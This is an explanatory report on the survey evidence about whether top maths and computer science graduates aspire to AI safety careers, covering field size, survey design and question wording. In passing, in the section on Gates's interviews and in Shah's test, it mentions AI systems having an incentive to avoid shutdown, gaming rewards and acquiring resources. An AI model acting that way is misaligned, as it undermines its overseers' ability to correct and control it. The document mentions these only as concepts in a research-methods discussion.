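# Do talented maths and computer science graduates want careers in AI safety? The survey evidence and its difficulties

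## What is being measured, and why does it matter?

AI safety is work meant to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence systems. It includes technical research, such as testing whether a language model will deceive its users, and governance, such as drafting the rules under which a company may release such a model. The field is small, and its funders and recruiters are interested in how it is seen by students with many career options, including the most talented graduates in mathematics and computer science. The question here is what share of those graduates want to work on AI safety, and whether that share is changing. There appears to be no survey that measures this directly in a representative sample. Researchers have asked students and graduates about related topics, such as concern about AI risk, interest in AI policy careers and general job preferences, so any answer has to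 rely on that indirect evidence.

### The work and the people who pay for it

*AI safety technical research*, by the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, places technical work on a spectrum from empirical to theoretical. At the empirical end, people experiment on existing models. They study why a neural network produces its output (interpretability), test whether a model has dangerous abilities (evaluation), or design safeguards to stop a system doing harm even if it has aims its makers never intended (control). Most of this work is programming. At the theoretical end, people prove theorems and build formal frameworks about the properties a safe system should have. Theoretical posts are scarcer, and most of the junior ones are probably in universities. In both kinds of work, research leads choose the projects and contributors carry them out.

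The employers are AI companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, university research groups, independent nonprofits and, increasingly, governments. Not everyone they hire does research. 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to reduce AI risk*, a page last modified in September 2026, links to nine AI-focused career paths, only one of which is technical safety research. The others include policy, security, hardware, advocacy, grantmaking and "fieldbuilding", which means recruiting and training people for the field. A mathematician who hopes to give out grants for AI safety research wants an AI safety career by any sensible definition, but would have to answer no if asked about becoming a safety researcher.

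An AI safety career is a job whose main purpose is AI safety, which excludes general AI work at a company that also does safety research. The distinction matters because the general AI job market is so much larger. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, defines AI development jobs as those that need specialised knowledge and contribute directly to the technical development of AI systems. It ran a classifier over American job advertisements from January 2010 to February 2026 and found about 1.6 million postings for such jobs. A computer science student who tells a pollster "I want to work in AI" most likely means one of those jobs.

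### How large the field is

The broadest recent count, from September 2025, is about 1,100 full-time equivalents (two half-time employees count as one), with roughly 600 in technical work and 500 in everything else. The person who compiled it searched for organisations on the web and with an AI research tool, visited their websites, and estimated how many people at each worked on safety. The lists included 70 technical organisations and 45 others. The same person's total for 2022 was 400.

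These totals are sums of guesses, some too low and others too high. They list 10 people at a Berkeley centre, but a researcher there put the number nearer 18. They list 25 at a Cambridge institute, but one of its members thought that perhaps a quarter of its staff worked on the relevant risks. The totals also omit most academics who study the same problems without using the label "AI safety".

In *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* (Mint, March 2026), the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson looked at the question from the companies' side. The large AI companies declined to give her staff figures, so she asked Glass.ai, a London business-intelligence firm, for an estimate. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles and identified 373 people in full-time safety work at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, a little over 3 per cent of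 their more than 11,000 employees. It counted broadly, including security staff, temporary fellows and even participants in bug bounties (schemes that pay outsiders to find flaws). OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic still called the estimate too low, though none offered a better one. Anthropic said that safety work runs through all its key teams, so a figure of 119 "materially understates" the number of its people who do it.

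The 2025 count has only about 105 people at the same companies, and no entry for xAI. Six months of hiring could hardly explain a gap that wide, so most of it must come from different definitions of who counts. Using Glass.ai's figure for these companies instead would raise the 2025 total for the whole field to nearly 1,400. Somewhat more than a thousand people seem to do this work full time, though how many more is quite uncertain.

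### Why anyone asks about graduates

One reason to measure students' career plans is that some of today's students will become researchers, and their plans can be known years before they produce any research. *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023), a list commissioned by Open Philanthropy (a large funder of AI safety, since renamed Coefficient Giving), includes a question on how far the average new computer science student in the United States would move up or down the SAT rankings between 2019 and 2025. The list explains that the answer would show whether AI was attracting more talented students as excitement about it grew, and that better researchers mean faster progress. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (2026), by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang, similarly treats the contest between American and Chinese AI models as essentially a contest for elite researchers.

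Both arguments concern AI in general. They apply to safety only if safety research also depends heavily on a small number of exceptional people, which is plausible, particularly for theory. 80,000 Hours tells readers that if they could have got into a top-ten doctoral programme in maths or theoretical computer science, that is a decent sign they would suit theoretical safety research. But this is a career adviser's rule of thumb, not a measurement of who later does good work. The SAT item had an importance rating of one star out of three.

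The other reason is prestige. A graduate with offers from a trading firm, a doctoral programme and an AI company can be choosy, so a shift in what such people want may reflect how their peers now rank the field. Prestige also reinforces itself, since students tend to go where the students they admire are going. But such a shift is weaker evidence of prestige than it looks, because a graduate may want the job for the money, the colleagues or the puzzles. Many technical safety researchers earn wages competitive with the Californian tech industry, according to 80,000 Hours. A rise in aspirations for any of these reasons would still help recruiters, but it would be little evidence of the field's standing.

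### The case that graduates are not the shortage

Some employers would say that the question should be about senior people rather than graduates. In the last quarter of 2025 John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS Research, an organisation that trains people for AI safety work through fellowships. He heard that talented junior researchers were arriving faster than organisations could absorb them, while senior people who could supervise them were scarce. Each senior person can mentor only a few juniors before the quality of the mentoring drops, even where there is money to hire more. So employers hold out for candidates who need almost no supervision, and many promising beginners never get into the field.

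Employers also told Teichman that having worked with a candidate, or hearing a strong endorsement from a trusted colleague, was far richer evidence than credentials, interviews or even publications, so a first-class degree counts for less than its holder might expect. They expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years, as AI systems take over the routine work of running experiments and writing code. In governance, the main gap was knowledge of policy combined with direct experience of government, neither of which a maths degree provides.

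MATS Research presents this as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. The interviewers chose the organisations from their own knowledge of the field and spoke to fewer people in governance than in technical work. MATS also runs one of the programmes that stand to gain if employers prefer candidates with a mentor's reference. Still, the central complaint has support from 80,000 Hours, which also blames a shortage of managers for the difficulty of getting a job in the field.

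If supervision limits hiring, student enthusiasm is a poor guide to the field's future size, because twice as many hopeful graduates will not produce twice as many researchers. The case for watching the most able graduates is less affected, since an organisation that can take on two beginners a year has good reason to care who they are. Graduates are also a source of senior researchers, although some of those arrive from other fields in mid-career. Graduates take years to become senior, so people who expect dangerous systems within a few years will put less weight on the class of 2026 than people who expect them in twenty.

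What graduates want is harder to establish than what employers want, which has been surveyed directly. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) describes a survey of 38 people who run AI safety organisations about whom they planned to hire and which qualities they found hardest to find.

### The fraction, and the steps towards a job

The quantity sought is simple to write:

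share who aspire = (top graduates who aspire to an AI safety career) ÷ (all top graduates)

Everyone counted in the numerator must also belong to the denominator. A count of enthusiastic students at an AI safety conference doesn't give a share, because nobody knows how many equally able students did not attend. The numerator and denominator also need definitions. "Top" might mean a degree from a famous university, high marks or a competition medal, and each choice gives a different denominator. "Aspire" might mean anything from mild interest to a first choice of career.

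The answer depends heavily on what "want" means. Suppose that, of 1,000 top graduates, 800 have heard of AI safety, 400 are concerned about the risks, 100 would consider a job in the field, 20 would put such a job first, 10 apply for one and 2 are in one a year later. A newspaper could accurately report 80 per cent, 40 per cent, 10 per cent or 2 per cent. Only the 10 per cent who would consider a job and the 2 per cent who would put one first are measures of aspiration, and the first figure is five times the second.

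The steps are awareness, concern, interest, first choice, application and employment, but people do not always take them in that order. Someone may apply for a safety post because the engineering is interesting, without being particularly worried about AI, while someone who worries a great deal may decide to become a doctor. Employment depends on employers as much as on graduates, since a hiring freeze would reduce the number of jobs taken without changing what graduates want. Teichman's interviewees told MATS Research that the leading AI companies move existing engineers into many of the roles that put safety methods into products, so a graduate who never planned to work on AI safety may end up doing so.

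Surveys usually measure one of these steps. Converting a figure for concern into a figure for first choices requires knowing what proportion of concerned graduates put the field first, which is what we are trying to find out.

In the invented example, 2 per cent of a class of 1,000 is only twenty people, but that is quite a lot for a field of little more than a thousand. Precision will matter because 2 per cent of a survey of 250 graduates is five respondents, and a few different answers could change the estimate substantially.

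### Some survey terms

The target population is the group that a survey is meant to describe. In CSET's survey of career preferences, it was recent PhD graduates from top-ranking AI universities in the United States. The sample is the people who answer, and 254 did so in that survey. A sample is representative when its make-up matches the population's. CSET's sample matched the population on gender, nationality and current country of employment, which is reassuring but doesn't guarantee a match on what people want from a job.

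Researchers rarely have a perfect list of the population, so they work from a sampling frame, the list or channel through which they reach people. If a maths department sends a questionnaire to its own mailing list, the frame is that list, which leaves out able mathematicians enrolled in physics. An opt-in sample is made up of people who chose to answer an open invitation, such as students who clicked on a link in an AI safety group's newsletter. Non-response bias arises when the people who answer differ from those who do not in what the survey is measuring. An email headed "Careers in AI safety" might well cause it, since students with no interest would delete the message.

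Two survey designs can track change. In a repeated cross-section, researchers ask a new sample of the same population the same questions each time, for example each year's final-year students, and learn whether graduates as a group have become more interested in AI safety careers. In a panel, they survey the same people again, for example the class of 2026 in 2028, and learn whether those who said they wanted the work went on to do it.

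## Who counts as a "top" or "elite" graduate?

A survey of top graduates must define the group in advance, because the definition determines the denominator of any percentage it reports. Recruiters can leave the group undefined because they can judge applications as they arrive. For example, the Oxford Mathematical Institute forwarded an invitation from the Cambridge AI Safety Hub to apply for a mentoring fellowship. The Hub addressed it to the institute's "exceptional students", leaving readers to decide whether the description fit them.

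The four most obvious definitions pick out quite different people.

| Definition of "top" | Who is in | Who is out | List of members | Use across countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree from a selective university or department | Everyone there, strong or weak | Able people who studied elsewhere | Universities hold the names; the public sees totals | Fair, though rankings disagree |
| High grades or test scores | The best of each class, or of those who sat the test | Late developers and people who test badly | Private records | Poor |
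| Success in a major contest | Quick, well-trained problem solvers | Anyone who never entered | Organisers publish names | Good for the International Mathematical Olympiad, poor for the Putnam |
| Later distinction, such as a Fields Medal | A few research mathematicians | Almost everybody | Public and complete | Good |

### Selective universities and departments

Where someone studied is the easiest definition to use, because a university can email its own students. Surveys at Harvard and at Peking and Tsinghua universities rely on it, as does CSET's survey of doctoral graduates. The size of the group is also known. American universities report their graduation totals by subject to the federal Department of Education, and CSET's *Leading the Charge* used five years of those totals to find which institutions produce the most graduates in AI-related fields. However, a university can do well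 on that measure just by being large.

Defining "top" graduates by their department requires a ranking of departments. A list of forecasting questions that Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2023 includes one on how many effective altruists will start machine learning doctorates at top-ten American departments between 2024 and 2030. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members treat AI risk as a priority.) The compilers asked in brackets whether a standard ranking could define "top 10". There are several rankings, but none is standard. *U.S. News & World Report* asks academics to rate departments, while the website CSRankings counts professors' papers at selected conferences. Neither assesses the students, and a department could easily come ninth on one and twelfth on the other. The choice was easier for a question about philosophy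 theses on AI safety, where the compilers used the top 50 departments in the Philosophical Gourmet Report, a ranking that most academic philosophers know.

Even with an agreed ranking, the number of effective altruists starting doctorates would be an odd measure of interest in AI safety. It could rise because departments expanded, and it would leave out people who care about safety but have no tie to the movement.

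Even when the universities have been chosen, the figures for them may not be available. In August 2019 Tamay (2019), a user of the forecasting website Metaculus, asked *What percent of undergrads at select US universities will be enrolled in introductory ML classes*. The 43 people who took part gave a combined estimate of 5.0 per cent, with a middle range of 4.4 to 5.7. Two years later the site resolved the question as "ambiguous", meaning the right answer was unclear, so the estimate was never checked against a real figure.

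The reason for that outcome is uncertain, but missing data is the most likely explanation. A companion question that opened on the same day, Metaculus' *How much will international AI and ML course enrollment grow over the 2019-2020 period* (2019), also ended as ambiguous, which suggests a problem with enrolment figures in general rather than with the particular universities. Course data for American universities is hard to assemble. The researcher interviewed in Education Next's *Higher Ed Has Withstood Past Innovative Shocks. AI Is Hitting Different* spent many years scraping catalogues and timetables from about a thousand of them. Vague wording could also explain both outcomes, since someone has to decide which courses at each university count as introductory machine learning. A survey avoids the need for course data by asking the students themselves, provided enough of them reply.

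A more basic objection to defining "top" by university is that how closely a university's prestige tracks its students' mathematical ability varies by country. Entry to the Indian Institutes of Technology depends mainly on a candidate's rank in a national examination, whereas American private universities also weigh essays, sport and sometimes family connections. A sample of "students at selective universities" from both countries would therefore mix students selected in different ways, and a difference between the countries might reflect admissions policy more than attitudes to AI.

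### Grades and test scores

Selecting by grades, such as taking the top tenth of each class, includes the best mathematicians at universities that a list of elite institutions would leave out, and excludes mediocre ones at MIT. It is debatable whether this is fairer, because a student who just misses the top tenth at MIT may be a stronger mathematician than most of those who make it elsewhere. Universities also keep marks private, so researchers have to rely on their cooperation or on what students report about themselves. There is no reliable way to convert a British first into an American grade average, since both the courses and the grading scales differ.

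A common test would solve the conversion problem, at least within one country. The 2023 forecasting list uses the SAT, the American university admissions test, for its question about new computer science students. But people take the SAT before they have studied any university mathematics, and strong mathematicians cluster at the maximum mark, so it can't separate the very good from the exceptional. Many American universities also stopped requiring it during the pandemic, which changed who takes it and who submits their scores.

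To find out whether more of the strongest students are choosing computer science, it would be better to measure the share of top scorers who choose it than the average score of everyone who does. If departments doubled their intake by admitting weaker students, the average would fall even if every brilliant student who used to choose the subject still did.

### Contests

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for school pupils, to which each country may send up to six. The Putnam is a yearly exam for undergraduates in the United States and Canada. The organisers of both publish the names of high scorers, so a researcher who defines "elite" by contest results can start from a list of people. No other definition offers such a list on a useful scale.

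The lists include and exclude some of the wrong people. China can send only six pupils to the IMO, the same number as Iceland, so the pupil who comes seventh in the Chinese selection can't compete, even though they might well have beaten most of the field. Pupils whose schools offer no coaching may never hear of the contest. IMO medallists are also teenagers, some of whom will go on to study medicine, so a researcher would have to find out which of them became maths or computer science graduates. A list that draws only on maths contests will also leave out many strong programmers, who have their own informatics olympiad and university competitions.

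It is also unclear how well contest results predict research ability. A contest problem has a known solution that someone can find in a few hours. For theoretical safety research, MATS wants people who are patient with questions that nobody has yet stated precisely, where finding a good mathematical statement is part of the job. A gold medal is good evidence of mathematical talent but weaker evidence of this patience. MATS also says that background matters less than demonstrated ability to do hard formal work, ideally with something written that its staff can read.

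How much the choice of definition matters is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose that selective departments produce 10,000 graduates in a year, of whom 500 have placed in a major contest. Suppose too that 20 per cent of those 500 aspire to an AI safety career, against 2 per cent of the other 9,500. If "top" means having placed in a contest, the share who aspire is 20 per cent. If it means having graduated from a selective department, the share is

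(500 × 0.20 + 9,500 × 0.02) ÷ 10,000 = (100 + 190) ÷ 10,000 = 2.9 per cent

One newspaper could report that a fifth of top graduates want to work on AI safety and another that fewer than 3 per cent do, and both would be right about the same graduates at the same time, because they define "top" differently. Recruiters who relied on the higher figure would also have a poor idea of where to look, because 190 of the 290 graduates who want to work on AI safety have never placed in a contest.

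The example also shows how a survey of all graduates could miss a change within the contest group. If aspiration in that group halved to 10 per cent, the figure for all 10,000 graduates would fall only from 2.9 to 2.4 per cent. In a random sample of 250, that is a drop from about seven aspirants to six, which is too small to distinguish from chance. Someone concerned with the field's prestige would still want to know that interest had halved among the most sought-after graduates.

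Comparisons between universities have a related weakness. If attitudes within each group were the same at every university, a department where a tenth of the graduates had placed in contests would show 3.8 per cent and a department with none would show 2 per cent. Researchers can address this fairly easily by asking about contest results in a survey of selective departments and reporting both figures, though they would still miss contest winners who studied elsewhere.

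### Fields Medals and other later honours

The International Mathematical Union awards the Fields Medal every four years to at most four mathematicians under 40. Only 68 people have received it, according to Qubit's *Elnyerte a matematika Nobel-díját, aztán bejelentette, hogy az OpenAI-hoz igazol* (2026). Winners come from different countries. Prothom Alo's *Fields medal awarded to 4 young mathematicians* lists the 2026 winners as two Chinese citizens, an American and a Canadian. A survey of medallists would be almost entirely male, since one of those winners, Hong Wang, is only the third woman to receive the medal since 1936. Computer science has no close equivalent, because its best-known honour, the Turing Award, tends to come later in a career.

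The 2023 forecasting list includes a proposed question on how many Fields Medallists will have spent at least a year trying AI safety research by 2025, 2030 and 2040. It rates the question three stars for importance, against one for the SAT question. Metaculus opened a version in March 2024, *Will a Fields medalist have spent at least a year trying AI safety research* (2024). Early on, 19 forecasters gave a 1 per cent chance that this would happen before 2026, 20 per cent before 2030 and 44 per cent before 2036. By June 2026 Metaculus had recorded "No" for the earliest date, and 24 forecasters put the chances for the later dates at 21 and 49.9 per cent.

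The next month one of the new medallists, Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto, announced that he would go to San Francisco to work on AI safety at OpenAI, as BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize* reported. By September his plans had changed. Be Giant's *Canada's star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence* reports that he co-founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute and will be its scientific director. Its first full research semester begins in January 2027.

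Accounts differ on what happened in between. *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit* (Jackson) reports that he founded the institute instead of taking the OpenAI post, while *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports that he took leave from Toronto to work at the company. The discrepancy makes little difference to the forecast, because even counting from January 2027, he will have completed a year by January 2028 if he stays, well before 2030. The 21 per cent from June now looks far too low, although people may dispute whether directing an institute counts as trying research.

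However, all this is very thin evidence about graduates. Tsimerman took his first degree at 18 and began graduate school at Princeton in 2006, according to Quanta Magazine (2026), so his medal came about twenty years after he graduated. Znews' *Thấy gì khi siêu sao làng Toán học đầu quân* dates his change of mind about AI to 2022, when he tried ChatGPT. He already had two IMO gold medals when he left Toronto, so a survey of contest winners in the class of 2006 could have included him, but it would almost certainly have recorded that he wanted to do mathematics.

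Znews also reports the four new medallists' answers when asked about their plans after the ceremony. One would continue working on partial differential equations, another wanted to try working on AI, one had no plans, and Tsimerman was going to OpenAI. These answers cover the whole of a very elite group, and the share aspiring to AI safety careers was 25 per cent, though it would have been zero if Tsimerman had chosen differently.

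The compilers may still have been right to rate the question highly as a sign of what could happen next. Hemmadi writes that the institute will bring up to 30 mathematics professors to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester. If some of them recommend the subject to their students when they return home, a medallist's career move will have affected what graduates want, and the effect could then show up in a survey of graduates.

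### Should mathematics and computer science be pooled?

Maths and computer science overlap enough to make a single figure for both tempting. Some universities award joint degrees in them, and theoretical safety research draws on both. If anything, surveying only these two subjects is too narrow for theoretical research. MATS also reports strong candidates from theoretical physics, formal philosophy and economic theory, and Jackson describes Tsimerman's institute as hiring dozens of theorists from mathematics, computer science, physics and other fields. A survey of maths and computer science graduates would miss an outstanding physicist who wants to work on AI safety.

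The case against pooling maths and computer science graduates is that the combined figure depends on how many graduates each subject has. Suppose that 2 per cent of 8,000 computer science graduates and 6 per cent of 2,000 maths graduates aspire to AI safety careers. The pooled share is 2.8 per cent. If the number of computer science graduates then falls to 4,000, the pooled share rises to 3.3 per cent, even though the share within each subject has not changed.

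An AI safety career may also mean something different to each group. A computer scientist who takes a job testing models is still doing computer science, but a pure mathematician may have to give up mathematics. Tsimerman found that hard even with a Fields Medal. According to Qubit, he told an interviewer that much of his identity was still tied to being a mathematician. So even if the same percentage of each group wanted an AI safety career, the mathematicians might be more committed. Researchers would do best to report the subjects separately and, in any combined figure, to keep each subject's weight the same from year to year.

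### Students, recent graduates or PhD holders?

Final-year students are the easiest to reach, since their departments have working addresses for them, and many have not yet committed to a career. Their answers are also the least tested by actual career choices, because a student who expects to spend the next five years on a doctorate can express an interest in AI safety without giving anything up.

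Recent graduates have had to choose a career, so their answers are more informative. But they have scattered, and their views may have shifted to fit their choice. Someone a year into a job at a trading firm has a motive to believe they wanted to go into trading all along.

PhD holders are closest to research posts, so CSET had good reason to survey them for a study of AI talent. But such a survey leaves out everyone who went straight from a first degree into industry, and everyone who left a doctorate to join an AI company, as the most eager people may have done. PhD holders also made their choices years ago. Someone who finishes a five-year doctorate in 2026 started it in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. And "selective" applies to different people at doctoral level, because a student from a little-known college can take a doctorate at Princeton.

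Final-year students are the best group for judging how AI safety compares with other careers among people who have plenty of options, because they are making that comparison now. An employer who wants to know how many trained researchers might apply in the next two years should survey PhD holders instead. Mixing the groups would make any trend hard to interpret, because a change in the ratio of students to PhD holders could alter the result by itself.

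## What counts as wanting an AI safety career?

The wording of survey questions matters because a student can truthfully say yes to one question about AI safety careers and no to another.

### Four ways to ask

"Would you consider a job in AI safety?" is the easiest question to say yes to, because a student can say yes while also considering trading, a doctorate or a friend's start-up. The answers can help a recruiter estimate how many people a good talk or a generous offer might persuade, but they are a poor guide to what those people will do if nobody approaches them.

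"Are you interested in AI safety?" is a worse question, because "interested" has two meanings. A student may enjoy reading about deceptive language models without wanting to study them for a living. Asking about interest in *working* on AI safety removes most of the confusion, but still leaves unclear how much interest is enough.

The question "Is AI safety your first choice of career?" makes students compare AI safety with every other option, so they can say yes to only one career. Of the four questions, it is the closest to what most people mean by wanting a career. But it misses students who rank AI safety a close second to an academic post in number theory, and some of them will end up working in AI safety because such posts are scarce.

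Asking students whether they have applied for a job in AI safety leaves less room for wishful thinking, because the question is about something they have already done. But the answer depends on the time of year, since many students have not applied for anything by October, and on whether employers are advertising posts for beginners. A student who answers yes may also have applied to forty employers without being particularly interested in safety.

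### Choosing one career or several

A researcher who offers students a list of careers must also decide how many they may tick, because the limit affects how the percentages should be read. A survey on another subject shows this. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), experts chose the three AI risks that most concerned them from a list of 24. Weapons and cyberattacks, the most popular choice, got 26.8 per cent. With three choices each, the average for a risk is 12.5 per cent, but with one choice each it would be 4.2 per cent. A score of 10 per cent would therefore be below average if experts had three choices and more than twice the average if they had one.

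In *Student Preconceptions of Artificial Intelligence*, Cowit and Fiesler asked computing students at the University of Colorado Boulder to choose the three most important of twelve subjects for a computing professional, and 28.2 per cent included AI. But by the same arithmetic, random choices would have given 25 per cent.

The results also depend on how finely the researcher divides the list of careers. If students can pick only one, and "AI safety research" and "AI policy" are separate options, those interested in the field will split between them. Letting students tick several options avoids this, but adding the totals for the two safety options then double-counts students who ticked both.

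### Open questions and lists

A list also reminds people of answers they would not have thought of themselves. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) used both a list and an open question in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, a preprint from University College London. In June and July 2024 they surveyed people who had posted papers in AI and related fields, and analysed 4,260 responses. The open question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted 3,718 answers into 51 categories, putting some answers into two or three. The most common categories were malicious use (10.6 per cent), misuse (9.9) and misinformation (8.8). Existential risk, meaning catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI, accounted for 3.4 per cent.

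When the same researchers chose negative effects from a list, the use of people's data without consent was among the three most common choices. But in the open answers, only 4.0 per cent mentioned privacy and 1.1 per cent mentioned training data. People evidently agree that many things are bad, even when those things are not their main worry.

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that only 3 per cent of AI researchers prioritise existential risks. This is a fair account of the answers, but the question allowed only one worry, so it cannot show how many researchers have a serious second one. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes a 2023 survey in which 2,778 AI researchers gave the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. The median answer was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording. The two results are compatible, because someone can put a 5 per cent chance on extinction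 and still worry most about misinformation, which they see every day. O'Donovan and colleagues reasonably object that asking for probabilities leaves out other ways of thinking about risk.

Their figure also depends on how they sorted the answers into categories. They counted "alignment and control" (4.0 per cent), unspecified fears about safety (1.6) and human disempowerment (1.0) separately from existential risk. The unspecified group included one researcher who wrote that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most mental work, was approaching before "we" were ready "in terms of safety". Combining all four categories could nearly triple the figure, to as much as 10 per cent, or somewhat less if some answers were in more than one category.

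An open-ended question about careers would probably give a low figure for similar reasons. A student who would tick "AI safety research" on a list might write "something in machine learning" in a blank space, and nobody could tell whether they meant safety.

### What students take "AI safety" to mean

Students may take "AI safety" to mean ethics, bias, computer security, government policy or the prevention of human extinction. In *Computing Specializations* (2023), Ojha, Perdriau and colleagues interviewed 17 computing students at a large American public university about AI and cybersecurity as specialisms. Their findings suggest how students might understand AI safety, although they did not ask about it.

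The students had narrow ideas of AI and cybersecurity. They thought of AI work as mathematics and training models, though very few could explain what training a model involved. They thought of cybersecurity as low-level programming and breaking into or defending systems. When they discussed the harm AI could do, they mentioned biased algorithms, search engines that reinforce prejudice and self-driving cars that hit people. A student with these ideas might well take an "AI safety job" to mean checking a hiring tool for racial bias. Whether that counts as preventing serious harm is debatable, but a funder worried about loss of control over AI is unlikely to have it in mind.

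The sample was small, and the team recruited it through student clubs at one university. The paper also appeared only a few months after ChatGPT, so students today have probably heard more about the dangers of advanced AI. But this may have added new meanings to the term "AI safety" without removing the old ones.

Some students also doubted their own ability. One told the interviewers she had considered taking an AI course but was afraid it would be too difficult. When Cowit and Fiesler surveyed a larger group of 106 about the students' beliefs, average agreement that work in AI is difficult was 3.5 on a scale from 1 to 4. A student may therefore turn down an AI safety career because they think they would fail at it. This should be less common among top graduates, but a recruiter would still want to distinguish self-doubt from a lack of interest.

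The obvious remedy is to define AI safety in the questionnaire. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports the AI Impacts survey, defines AI safety research as AI-related research whose primary aim is to minimise the risks of AI systems rather than to improve their capabilities. Its examples include research on long-term existential risks, mathematical proofs that AI software meets its specification, and policy research on how to maximise AI's public benefits. The last example makes the definition very broad, since an economist who studies how to bring AI tutors to poor schools could qualify. An item about AI policy careers, such as the one in Weichert and Eldardiry's student survey, is too narrow because it leaves out technical research.

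The questionnaire also has to state that a job at an AI company counts as a safety career only if the job's main purpose is safety. Otherwise one student may count any job at Anthropic, while another thinks the same job makes AI more dangerous.

### Gates's interviews with AI researchers

The nearest thing to a direct question about this kind of work comes from interviews with people already in AI research. For *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in February and March 2022. Alignment is the part of AI safety concerned with making systems pursue the aims that people intend. Gates chose 92 of the researchers at random from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and found the other five through recommendations. The invitation did not mention AI safety, and Gates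 recalls that fewer than 5 per cent of the people approached in the conference sample agreed to take part. Those who did tended to be friendly and have some free time, or to want the fee.

Gates presented two arguments for concern. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and the second was that they will have an incentive to avoid being shut off. Gates asked the researchers whether each argument seemed valid, then asked some of them whether they would work on alignment. The wording of this second question varied between conversations and was sometimes closer to "What would cause you to work on it?"

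| Answer | Researchers |
|---|---|
| Yes, already working on alignment | 3 |
| Interested in long-term safety, with reservations | 13 |
| No | 35 |
| No usable answer, mostly because Gates did not ask | 46 |

Of the 97 people interviewed, 16 (16 per cent) said yes or expressed interest. But Gates asked only 55 of them, and as a share of those 55 the figure is 29 per cent. That is probably too high, because Gates, to avoid annoying people, tended not to ask those who rejected the arguments or thought AGI would never happen. The 16 per cent figure counts everyone Gates didn't ask as a no, including people who weren't asked only because their interviews came early in the series. The true share for this group is probably between the two. If aspiration means wanting to enter a field, the three who already worked in it should not count at all.

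Gates had expected the question to measure sympathy with the arguments but came to think it did so poorly. Many researchers seem to have understood it more practically, as asking whether they were free to take on an alignment project close to their existing research, and some also took alignment to mean ethics. Researchers who rejected the arguments had a lower average h-index (a score based on how many well-cited papers someone has written), but Gates found no difference in h-index between researchers who were more and less willing to work on alignment. Eminent researchers may therefore be more sympathetic to the field without being more likely to join it, which is a good reason not to use sympathy as a stand-in for career plans.

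Five to six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers and got replies from 82. Of these, 42 (51 per cent) said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15 per cent) said it had led them to take some new action at work. None of those 12 had expressed interest in alignment research during the interview. This is a reason not to take stated interest at face value, but it is too weak to show that people who express interest don't act on it. If interest had no connection with action, there would be roughly a one in ten chance that none of the interested researchers would be among the 12, even if all 13 of them had replied. A "new action" could also be something quite minor.

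Graduates have less to lose from changing direction than established researchers do, so they might interpret the question differently. Even so, describing a particular job or project would help more than asking about "alignment research" in general.

### Shah's three-part test

Another approach is to break a vague attitude into parts that someone can judge one at a time. In 2020 Ought, an AI research organisation, ran a competition to predict how the safety researcher Rohin Shah would answer the question "When will a majority of AGI researchers agree with safety concerns?" To make the question precise, Shah imagined talking every year to 2,000 top AI researchers, made up of the 1,000 best paid in industry and the 1,000 most cited in academia. After each conversation he would answer yes or no to three questions:

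1. Is this person's work related to AGI?
2. Do they broadly understand the main concerns of the safety community?
3. Do they agree that at least one of those concerns is unsolved, and that nobody should build superintelligent AGI until someone solves it?

The measure is then

share who agree = (people with three yeses) ÷ (people with a yes to question 1)

Someone who has never heard of the concerns stays in the denominator and counts as not agreeing. Shah would also count a person as understanding the concerns only if they grasped reward gaming (a system getting a high score in a way its designers did not intend), instrumental convergence (the idea that systems with very different goals would have similar reasons to seek resources and avoid being shut off) and the difficulty of teaching a machine what people value.

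Even with this much detail, the competition's entrants disagreed about the terms. Some wondered whether "related to AGI" covered people who worked on language models, and Shah said it did. One entrant had found these people much less familiar with safety concerns than people who trained systems by trial and error. Others thought most AGI researchers would already pass the test of understanding, since they knew about reward gaming. Shah replied that he required them to understand all three ideas, and that many people call safety important without knowing why. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) supports his caution, since it found that many AI experts had limited exposure to core safety concepts.

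The worst ambiguity was in the phrase "build superintelligent AGI". One entrant pointed out that almost nobody would agree to wait if this included early theoretical work, but well over half probably already would if it meant only the last stage of training a finished system. Shah had meant something like the last stage.

Another entrant went through the 20 most cited AI researchers and guessed that nine might qualify, of whom seven would agree. He then noticed that he had misread the formula and should have included people who did not understand the concerns in the denominator. After correcting this and changing some other assumptions, he estimated the share at about 25 per cent.

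The method would transfer well to careers. A researcher could count students as aspiring to an AI safety career only if they can say roughly what such a job involves and also rank it first. This would exclude students who just like how the career sounds. Having an expert interview everybody would be expensive, but one written question about what the work involves would achieve much of the same result.

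### Answers that please

Survey respondents sometimes give the answer they think will make a good impression, which researchers call social desirability bias. Ojha and colleagues worried that students would not admit to believing stereotypes, so they let students mix their own views with ones they had heard from others. That probably made the students more candid, but it also made their own beliefs harder to identify.

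Preventing serious harm sounds admirable, so social desirability will probably raise the number of students who say they would consider doing it for a living. It could have the opposite effect in a department where the professors think talk of human extinction is silly. Anonymous questionnaires reduce both pressures. In Gates's interviews, by contrast, the researchers were answering someone who had just spent most of an hour explaining why AI might be dangerous. The same person then asked them whether the conversation had had a lasting effect, and politeness may account for some of the 51 per cent who said it had.

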